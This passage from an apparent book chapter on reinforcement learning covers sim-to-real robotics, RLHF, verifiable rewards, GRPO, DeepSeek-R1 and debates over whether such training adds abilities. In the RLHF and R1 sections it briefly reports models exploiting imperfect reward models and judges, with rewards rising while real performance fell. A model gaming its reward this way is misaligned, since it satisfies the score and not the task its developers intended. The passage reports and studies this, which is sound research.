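Other researchers accepted that learning would take a huge amount of experience and moved the training into simulation. Eric Jang, who worked on robots at Google, gave the usual reasons in *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021). Simulated experiments are safer and easier to repeat, and nobody has to maintain thousands of robots that wear down at different rates. A simulator can also produce a new dataset cheaply whenever programmers change the code.

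No simulator matches the world exactly, so a policy may learn to depend on an amount of friction that the real robot doesn't have. *Domain randomisation* varies properties such as friction, weight and camera position at random between training episodes. A policy that works across a wide range of these values may also work on the real robot, if the robot's values fall within that range.

In 2018 OpenAI used this method to teach a human-like robot hand to turn a block to a requested position. With randomisation, training took about 100 years of simulated experience, which a large cluster of computers produced in 50 hours. Without randomisation, the policy needed only about three years to do equally well in simulation. On the real hand, however, that policy completed a median of 0 rotations before it dropped the block or got stuck, compared with 13 for the policy trained with randomisation.

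The policy had a memory, so it could adapt to the particular hand it was controlling. After five seconds of simulated handling, its internal state showed in about 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Adapting in this way is a practical answer to the robot zookeeper's problem of acting well without knowing which zoo it was in.

A year later, OpenAI trained the same hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. This time it widened the range of random conditions automatically whenever the policy performed well in the current range, and training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble took 15 face turns to undo, and in 20% when it took 26. OpenAI used reinforcement learning only to control the hand, while a conventional program worked out which faces to turn.

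OpenAI closed its robotics team in October 2020, and the news came out in July 2021. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, said that robotics lacked the data that had allowed rapid progress in other areas. A spokesperson said that other approaches, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, were producing faster progress. The company saw data as the problem even after 13,000 simulated years of training, because that training covered only one hand and one cube.

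### Why walking was easier

Simulation worked much better for legged robots. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues ran thousands of simulated robots at once on one graphics processor and trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues reported that a robot trained in simulation had completed a mountain hike in Switzerland in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner's estimate for people.

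Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe a common training method. A "teacher" policy first learns by PPO with access to almost everything in the simulator, including the terrain, the friction and any pushes on the robot. A "student" policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only recent readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors. The student therefore has to infer conditions such as slippery ground from how the robot's legs have been moving.

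According to the thesis *From Simulation to Reality*, control policies trained in simulation transferred to six robots within weeks. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, said that its simulation-trained walking policy worked on the real robot with no changes. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, cited Figure as a success but noted that the approach works less well for many other tasks.

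Walking suits simulation because the main contact is between feet and ground, which a simulator can represent reasonably well. If one step lands slightly wrong, the next can correct it, and the reward is easy to calculate from the robot's speed and posture. A hand, by contrast, has to deal with objects that vary in shape and softness, and a small error at the moment of contact can ruin the attempt.

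In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, Hughes (2026) tested a robot arm trained with domain randomisation on picking up objects from a table. When the table was only 6 mm higher than expected, the arm lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts, and 53.3% of attempts triggered a safety stop. Fitting a flexible gripper, which absorbed the height error, raised the lifts to 63.3% and cut the safety stops to 16.7% with no change to the policy.

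### Results in industry

A few projects used reinforcement learning, or something close to it, to help run real equipment. The best known cooled Google's data centres. In 2016 DeepMind said its system had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. That system learned from historical sensor data to predict the effect of different settings, and it recommended changes to human operators. This was closer to supervised learning than to trial and error. A 2018 version controlled the equipment directly, within safety limits, and saved about 30% on average. When Google and DeepMind later tested reinforcement learning on the cooling systems of two commercial sites, they reported savings of 9% and 13%.

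Loon, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. A balloon can only go up or down, so to stay near one place it has to find winds blowing in the right direction. Marc Bellemare and colleagues trained a controller in a simulator built from past weather data, then tested it over the Pacific for 39 days. It kept balloons within 50 km of their target 79% of the time, compared with 72% for Loon's existing controller. Alphabet announced Loon's closure in January 2021, less than two months after the results appeared, because the business was not viable.

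In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller for a tokamak, a machine that uses magnets to confine extremely hot gas, or plasma, for nuclear fusion research. The controller learned in a physics simulator and then adjusted 19 magnetic coils thousands of times a second on the real machine. It held the plasma in several shapes and could also hold two separate plasmas at once. Each experiment lasted only a couple of seconds, though, and a new shape required new training. In follow-up work, the team had to make the shapes more accurate and the training faster.

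Researchers still disagree about how well reinforcement learning works for chip design. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported that a reinforcement learning agent could arrange the large components of a chip in under six hours, and that its layouts were as good as or better than those of human engineers. Google used some of them in its own AI chips. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, generally did better.

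Google replied that Cheng's team had not pretrained the agent on other chips, as the original work had, and had given it much less computing power. Nature reviewed the original paper, which it had published, and added further information in 2024 but did not retract it. Google has released code but not the designs of its own chips, so outsiders cannot repeat the main comparison. The layouts were good enough for real chips, but that does not show that reinforcement learning was the best way to make them.

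### Why there were so few

In 2019 Gabriel Dulac-Arnold, Daniel Mankowitz and Todd Hester listed nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems. A real system produces little data, and sometimes the learner has only an older controller's records. There may be many sensors and controls, long delays before an action has an effect, and conditions that the sensors don't measure or that change over time. The controller has to respect safety limits and decide fast enough. Its owners usually have several goals, such as low cost and little wear, and they want to understand its decisions.

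Atari has almost none of these obstacles, and the industrial projects avoided some of the worst. The balloons and the tokamak had good simulators, the data centres had years of records and an ordinary control system to fall back on, and chip layout takes place in software. The existing methods were also harder to beat than in games. Engineers had already built a controller for the balloons that was on target 72% of the time, and few companies would adopt a new, less predictable system for an extra seven percentage points.

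*Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world* (Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron, 2021) reviewed the many solutions proposed for these and other obstacles. Researchers had tested them mostly in simulation and usually against one obstacle at a time, although a real system may present most obstacles at once. They had also largely ignored what happens once a system is installed and somebody has to operate it.

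### Robots that start by imitating people

By 2021 practice time was no longer the main problem for simple robot skills. In *How to train your robot with deep reinforcement learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021) reported that real robots could learn to open a door or stack toy bricks in two to four hours. But policies that learned from camera images could handle only the objects they had trained on, and even a few hours per skill was too long if every new object needed its own training. Changes in the camera images also easily disrupted these policies, and someone had to build a way for the robot to detect whether it had succeeded.

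Most current work therefore starts with imitation. Companies have people control robots remotely and use these demonstrations to train *vision-language-action* models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The 20-choice task shows why this helps. At one attempt per minute, a random policy would need about two years to succeed once. A policy that gets each choice right 90% of the time would need about eight minutes, which is practical on a real robot.

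*The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (Vedder, November 2026) argued that robots would follow the path of language models, which first learned by imitating text and then improved through reinforcement learning. Vedder's evidence that the first stage had begun includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which trained partly on first-person video of people and on recordings of remote-controlled robots, and could control robots on basic tasks without further training.

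Vedder expects robots trained only by imitation to be too unreliable. To fix this, people currently watch a robot, correct its mistakes, and add the corrections to the training data, but Vedder thinks doing this for every new task is unrealistic. The remaining problem is to make reinforcement learning work for robots. Vedder is confident that the answer is to copy real scenes into a conventional physics simulator, train the policy there, and transfer it to the real robot.

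Some of the best evidence for the second stage comes from real robots. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported on π\*0.6, a model that first learned from demonstrations and then practised on real robots, with people stepping in to correct some of its mistakes. A value function estimated which actions had made success more likely, and the model was trained to favour them. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, the company reported that this training more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Le Fil Robotique's *Trouve ce que tu ne sais pas faire* (2026) describes FIND, another method that improves such models by reinforcement learning in the real world.

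Other groups are trying to make simulations easier to build. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns one real task into many simulated versions for training and testing. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses work by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and colleagues, who had AI coding agents build the simulations and write the reward functions, with no human demonstrations. This could remove much of the manual work that made reward design so frustrating for Irpan.

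O'Shei objects that a policy trained this way adapts to the simulator's assumptions instead of the friction, loose joints and sensor noise of a real machine. This objection also weakens Vedder's comparison with language models. A model that learns to write programs can run them during training just as a user would, but a robot that practises in simulation still has to cope with real conditions, such as a table that is 6 mm too high.

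## How language models made reinforcement learning practical, 2019 to 2025

In a December 2016 talk, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning was the bulk of it, supervised learning was the icing, and "the cherry on the cake is reinforcement learning" (quoted in Lambert, *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*). LeCun used "unsupervised learning" to mean predicting any part of the data from the rest, such as the next frames of a video.

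The comparison was about how much information a learner gets. In slides from the following month, LeCun (2017) estimated this at "a few bits for some samples" in reinforcement learning, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample in supervised learning, and millions of less reliable bits in unsupervised learning. He added that this was "not a jab at RL", which Facebook's researchers also worked on. In a later version, LeCun (2019) called the bulk of the cake *self-supervised* learning.

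Pretraining a language model is self-supervised learning. The model learns to predict each next token in a document, and the document already contains that token, so nobody has to label anything. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens this way, and much of the field's attention moved to pretraining.

Early results with text also suggested that reinforcement learning contributed little. Researchers had used it to refine translation programs, with a reward such as BLEU, an automatic score for how closely a translation matches a human one. According to the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), isolated experiments had shown some gains, but they were difficult to repeat with stronger programs. In one case, human raters did not see the improvement that BLEU had measured.

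In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Choshen, Fox and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning probably helped only when the pretrained program was already close to the correct translation. They also suspected that some gains were unrelated to the reward and came from the program giving higher probability to words that were already the most likely.

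A follow-up, *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), tested this by giving every translation the same reward. The program became more certain, but its BLEU score stayed at 19.7, while real rewards raised it to 24.3. The reward did matter, though ordinary supervised training on the new texts reached 28.3. Starting from random weights, the methods would fail because no sampled translation would earn any reward.

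### Learning from human preferences

GPT-3 could write fluently but often did not do what people asked. When OpenAI's researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, and the request could plausibly have been the start of a list of writing exercises.

OpenAI's remedy was *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of human preferences. OpenAI had already tried it on GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to the larger GPT-3 in three steps to produce InstructGPT.

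1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts by supervised learning, so that it imitated the contractors.
2. For 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the *reward model*, which gives any response a score.
3. The fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its responses, and PPO adjusted the model to get higher scores. This step needed no further human labels.

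The gap between two reward model scores predicts which response a person would prefer. If one response scores a point higher than another, the predicted chance that a person would prefer it is about 73%. Each episode consists of one prompt and one response, so the language model never has to plan for rewards in a later exchange.

The weak point is the reward model. OpenAI tested reward models on contractors whose rankings they had not seen, and they predicted the preferred response about 70% of the time. That is nearly as often as the contractors agreed with each other, but it still leaves many mistakes for PPO to exploit. The further a model moves from the kind of text the contractors ranked, the less its score means. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

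R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model from step 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers call this a *KL penalty* because the average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If π makes a response ten times as likely as π₀ does, the penalty is 2.3β.

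The best possible policy under this penalty has a simple form, which *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training can therefore only reweight responses that the starting model might have written. Suppose one response scores 1 point higher than all the others and β is 0.1. Its weight relative to the others rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If its probability started at 10%, it ends above 99.9%. If it started at one in a billion, it ends at about one in 45,000, so the model will still almost never write it.

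A smaller β lets the model change more, which is safe only with a good reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reported that lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325 improved results with large reward models but not with small ones.

RLHF was thus a light adjustment to a model that had learned nearly everything beforehand. For the largest InstructGPT, it took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The contractors still preferred that model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred those of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

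InstructGPT also wrote a story in French about a frog, although over 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues saw this as a sign that its ability to follow instructions had generalised to languages and tasks the contractors had barely covered. Few earlier game-playing agents had generalised in a similar way. InstructGPT probably did so because GPT-3, the model it was fine-tuned from, could already write French.

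### Replacing the reward model with a checker

For some tasks nobody needs to model human preferences, because a program can check whether the answer is right. If a model has to add up the prime numbers below 20, the program gives a reward of 1 when the response ends with 77. If the task is to write code, the program runs the code on a set of tests. Training with these rewards is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a name that Nathan Lambert and colleagues introduced in November 2024 with their open model Tülu 3.

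The first successful reasoning models trained this way were OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. OpenAI published little about how it had trained o1, so most public knowledge of the method comes from DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

As Raschka explains in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, RLHF with PPO uses four large networks: the model in training, a frozen copy of it for the KL penalty, a reward model, and a value model that estimates the expected reward for an unfinished response. Using a checker removes the need for the reward model. DeepSeek also dropped the value model by using an algorithm it had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

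### GRPO step by step

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) compares several answers a model gives to the same question. For example, the model might write eight answers to a maths problem, two of them correct.

1. The checker gives the two correct answers a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.
2. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is 0.433.
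3. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*: (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 for a correct answer and (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58 for a wrong one.
4. The update makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

GRPO replaces the return in the basic policy-gradient rule with the advantage, using the group's mean as the baseline. It also limits the size of each update, as PPO does.

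| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success. But if all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Lambert's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* lists many teams that therefore test their problems beforehand and keep those the model solves roughly 20% to 80% of the time.

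According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often uses far more answers per prompt than earlier methods, and larger groups of answers help with hard problems. DeepSeek used groups of 16. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, about 81% of such groups will contain at least one correct answer. If it solves the problem one time in 10,000, about 0.16% will.

GRPO's credit assignment is crude. If a correct answer is 5,000 tokens long, every token gets the same advantage, including those in any false start that the model later abandoned. A value model could in principle do better, but DeepSeek found that hard to achieve. The final reward is difficult to predict from a half-finished answer because the model may later detect a mistake and start again.

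In a test on maths problems, PPO with its usual setting of λ = 0.95 did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close at λ = 1. As in TD-Gammon, λ controls how far the learner relies on its own later estimates, and at 1 it uses only the actual result. So training worked best without bootstrapping. DeepSeek also used each batch of answers only once before generating new ones, which kept the data close to the current policy. Of the deadly triad, only function approximation is fully present in GRPO.

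DeepSeek kept a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, which let the model move far from its starting point. Many later teams dropped the penalty for maths because a checker is much harder to exploit than a reward model. Lambert notes, however, that the penalty has been returning in long agent tasks, where it keeps training stable.

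### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek gave the model no examples of reasoning to imitate. It prompted the model to reason before answering, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the required format.

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. R1-Zero got 15.6% of its answers right at the start of training and 77.9% after 10,400 steps, well above the average human competitor. When it answered each problem 16 times and only the most common answer counted, it scored 86.7%.

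MATH is a collection of problems at five levels of difficulty. Accuracy soon reached 90% to 95% on the easy levels and rose from about 55% to 90% on the hardest.

Its answers also grew much longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the model was not rewarded for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became frequent only after about 8,000 steps. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" and presented it as evidence that the model had developed better ways to solve problems without being taught them.

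Some of the improvement came from allowing longer answers. After 8,200 training steps, DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The base model had also been trained on a great deal of maths and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have learned some of these habits from that data.

To check that R1-Zero had not simply learned its reasoning from o1, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024, the month before o1. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-following version of the same model.

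R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also poor at writing and general conversation. To fix these problems, DeepSeek trained R1, the model it released for general use, in four stages.

First, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, which people and another model had rewritten in a readable, conversational style. It then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with an extra reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model again on all of them. Finally, it used more reinforcement learning, on checkable problems and general requests.

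The table shows the effect of each stage. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a language model acting as a judge prefers the tested model's responses to those of a reference model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1 after the first fine-tuning | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 after the first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 after the second fine-tuning | 78.1% | 62.1% |
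| R1, finished | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The extra work added only two points on AIME, but it produced a model that people could use. The finished R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics, scoring 79.8% to o1's 79.2%, and was slightly behind it on a set of graduate-level science questions.

DeepSeek had no checker for general requests, so it went back to reward models, and the earlier problem of rewards rising without better performance returned. In one run the reward kept rising while the model's results on programming contests got worse. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

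*DeepSeek-R1* also describes two methods that failed. The first rewarded each step of the reasoning, which should have improved credit assignment. But steps were difficult to define and check, and the model learned to exploit the judge. The second was tree search in the style of AlphaZero. Text allows far more continuations than the few dozen moves available in a chess position, and DeepSeek could not train a value model good enough to guide the search.

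### Which old obstacles this removed

The biggest change was in exploration. A random policy almost never earns a first reward in Montezuma's Revenge or the task requiring 20 correct choices. A base model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time needs about six attempts on average to get its first correct answer, and a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 93% of the time. DeepSeek gave the same explanation, that pretraining had enabled the model to write plausible solutions and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning also leads to solutions that the base model could never have written.

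Text also gives very different tasks the same actions, since a proof, a program and a letter all consist of tokens. AlphaZero needed separate networks for chess and Go, partly because the two games have different moves. DeepSeek could train one policy on 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, and a habit such as checking a calculation can be useful in all four.

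The third obstacle was the time and effort needed to judge attempts. Comparing a number with the correct answer takes almost no time, needs no human grader, and leaves few loopholes for the model to exploit. There is also no gap between simulation and reality, unlike in robotics.

This advantage covers only some tasks. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily check them, and did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because running the tests took too long. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. That was seven points above DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, compared with a 41-point difference on AIME.

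### Why it had not worked earlier

The main ideas all predate 2024. In 2022, a method called STaR trained a language model on its own written reasoning, keeping only the attempts that reached the right answer. This is close to a policy gradient. Other groups used tests or proof checkers as rewards. Lambert says these methods either did not scale as far as R1's or made the model worse at everything else.

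Lambert gives three reasons for the change. Training had become stable enough for many teams to use, although it was still a research problem. Maths and code provided clean rewards. The base models had also become good enough, as several groups found this kind of training viable only with models from about 2024 onwards. Long reasoning also needs a model that can handle long texts. GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, too few for most of R1-Zero's solutions.

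Lambert had earlier taken a different view in Interconnects' *An unexpected RL Renaissance*, the summary of a talk from early 2025, calling it increasingly obvious that RLVR works on old models and asking why the field had overlooked it. Both views have some merit. *DeepSeekMath* had already used GRPO on a model with 7 billion weights in February 2024, and raised its score on the MATH problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. The gain was useful, but too small to suggest a new kind of model.

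DeepSeek's own failures support the idea that a model needs some minimum ability before reinforcement learning can improve it much. Its first attempts used models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and neither model improved meaningfully on AIME. Both began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Reinforcement learning alone brought large gains only in models with 32 billion weights or more.

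Size is only part of the explanation, though. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collected the results of teams that had applied RLVR directly to base models. Xiaomi's MiMo, with 7 billion weights, scored 56.4% on AIME 2024. Qwen2.5-32B, more than four times as large, scored 47.0%, and Qwen2.5-Math, also with 7 billion weights, scored 43.3%.

Before any reinforcement learning, Xiaomi had prepared MiMo for reasoning by changing the mix of its training text in three stages. Many developers now add a stage called *midtraining*, with a larger share of maths and code, between general pretraining and reinforcement learning. Lambert concludes from MiMo that midtraining sets the upper limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. The comparison offers some support for this, but it does not isolate the effect of midtraining because the teams also used different problems, settings and amounts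 of training.

A small model can also learn to reason by imitating a stronger model's solutions, a process called *distillation*. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B on R1's solutions, and the distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 without any reinforcement learning of its own, compared with 47.0% from reinforcement learning alone.

Many groups then tried to improve R1's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion weights, by further reinforcement learning. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested the results and found that most of these models were not meaningfully better than the one they had started from. One team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but its model showed no statistically significant improvement when retested. Two other models improved on AIME 2024 but not significantly on the 2025 problems, which suggests overfitting to the earlier test. Only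 DeepScaleR was clearly better on all the tests.

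## Does this training add abilities or select existing ones? 2025 and 2026

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. The model may have learned to solve problems that the base model could not, or the base model may already have solved most of the test problems occasionally, and training only made it succeed more often. If the second explanation is right, pretraining sets a limit that reinforcement learning can approach but not exceed.

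A score based on one answer per problem can't separate these explanations, so researchers give the model many attempts.

### Counting attempts

*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model's score on a test is its average success rate over the problems. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 1% of the time, and training raises that rate to 90% on 80 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 20.

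| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 72% |
| 16 | 15% | 80% |
| 64 | 47% | 80% |
| 256 | 92% | 80% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants a single answer. But with 161 or more attempts, the base model solves more of the problems, because the trained model can no longer solve 20 of them.

Researchers don't know p, so they draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers picked at random from those n include at least one correct answer. If one of four answers is correct and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs include the correct answer, so pass@2 is 50%.

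### The curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on a large scale in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared base models with 7 to 32 billion weights from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR. They tested the models on six sets of problems, from school arithmetic to AIME, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested models on programming and on questions that combine text with pictures.

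The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts, and overtook them with more. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

Yue's team also trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and followed its progress. The figures are percentages.

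| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, so the model was overfitting much as the CoinRun agents had. At 256 attempts, it was less than a point behind the base model at first, and the gap grew with further training. But three of the six algorithms tested finished level with the base model or slightly above it on new problems.

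The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion as the curves. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the base model had also solved.

The team also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. The solutions looked like ones the base model already tended to write, but this check covered only two problems. Distillation had a different effect, as a model that had learned from R1's solutions scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts.

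Yue and colleagues suggested that pretraining both makes reinforcement learning work and limits it. Pretraining lets the base model get some answers right early on, but it also shapes almost everything the model writes during training, and most outputs that depart from its usual patterns are nonsense that earns no reward. Making the trained model's outputs more random at test time did not close the gap with the base model. The researchers limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model. They thought that better exploration or tasks with many rounds of feedback might help.

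### When does a model already have an ability?

A program that types at random will eventually produce any proof, as Yue's team acknowledged. So the claim that a base model "already" has an ability is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts.

In the task that requires 20 correct choices, a random policy has a pass@256 of about 0.02%, so training that raises each choice from 50% to 90% correct would count as adding an ability on that measure. With ten million attempts, the random policy would almost certainly succeed, and the same training would count as selecting an existing ability. Part of the disagreement is about how many attempts to allow, and experiments can't settle that part.

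The number of attempts also matters in practice. One correct answer in 256 is useful to a programmer whose tests can reliably identify it, but nearly useless to someone who asks a question and gets one reply.

### Rewards that carry no information

If training mostly selects abilities the model already has, a poor reward might work almost as well as a good one, since the model would not have to learn new abilities from it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model whose pretraining concentrated on mathematics. Before training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH collection.

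| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: half of all responses, at random | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones, but the result depended heavily on the model. Wrong and random rewards almost never helped Llama and OLMo models, and OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards.

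Qwen2.5-Math has an unusual habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, even when the rewards were meaningless. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0% of the time. If those two rates stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% would lift the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%. The increase in code would therefore explain only about 8 of the 21 points gained from random rewards.

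Random rewards also move the model in a consistent direction, which is odd. Shao and colleagues trace this to the limit that GRPO places on each update. With a limit of 20%, training stops pushing a token down once its probability has fallen from 90% to 72%. The upper limit would be 108%, which no probability can reach, so increases are not restricted. Random rewards push tokens up as often as down, but because only the decreases are limited, tokens that were already likely gain on balance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes such training as mainly changing how predictable the model's output is.

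### Had the model seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that much of the effect has a simpler explanation, which is that the model had memorised test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released after the Qwen model, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero. It had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 problems in pretraining, so a reward could raise its score by making recall more likely.

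To rule out this possibility, Wu's team generated new arithmetic problems of any length they wanted. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

The team also found that Qwen's base models do much worse when they receive questions in the official chat format. Part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to this format, which brought its score back to what the untrained model gets without it. This may explain some of the gain that the Python habit doesn't.

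*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers in the network that seem to switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Shao's own results also fit the contamination account. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage over the other rewards, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The row for one training problem uses a method from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025). *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen maths problem can improve results even in physics, chemistry and biology. A single problem can't contain the methods needed for hundreds of others, so most of such a gain must come from abilities the model already had. When Shao's team tried the one-problem method on other families of models,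 it often didn't improve results.

These experiments show that a large rise in a Qwen model's score on a well-known test is weak evidence of new ability. They are less informative about training with correct rewards on new problems. In Wu's arithmetic tests, such training raised the model's score above the team's estimate of the base model's upper limit. However, for MATH-500 the team had set that limit at pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, which is far fewer than the hundreds of attempts Yue's team allowed.

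### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Another objection is that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of giving the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. A high pass@1024 score therefore need not reflect any mathematical ability.

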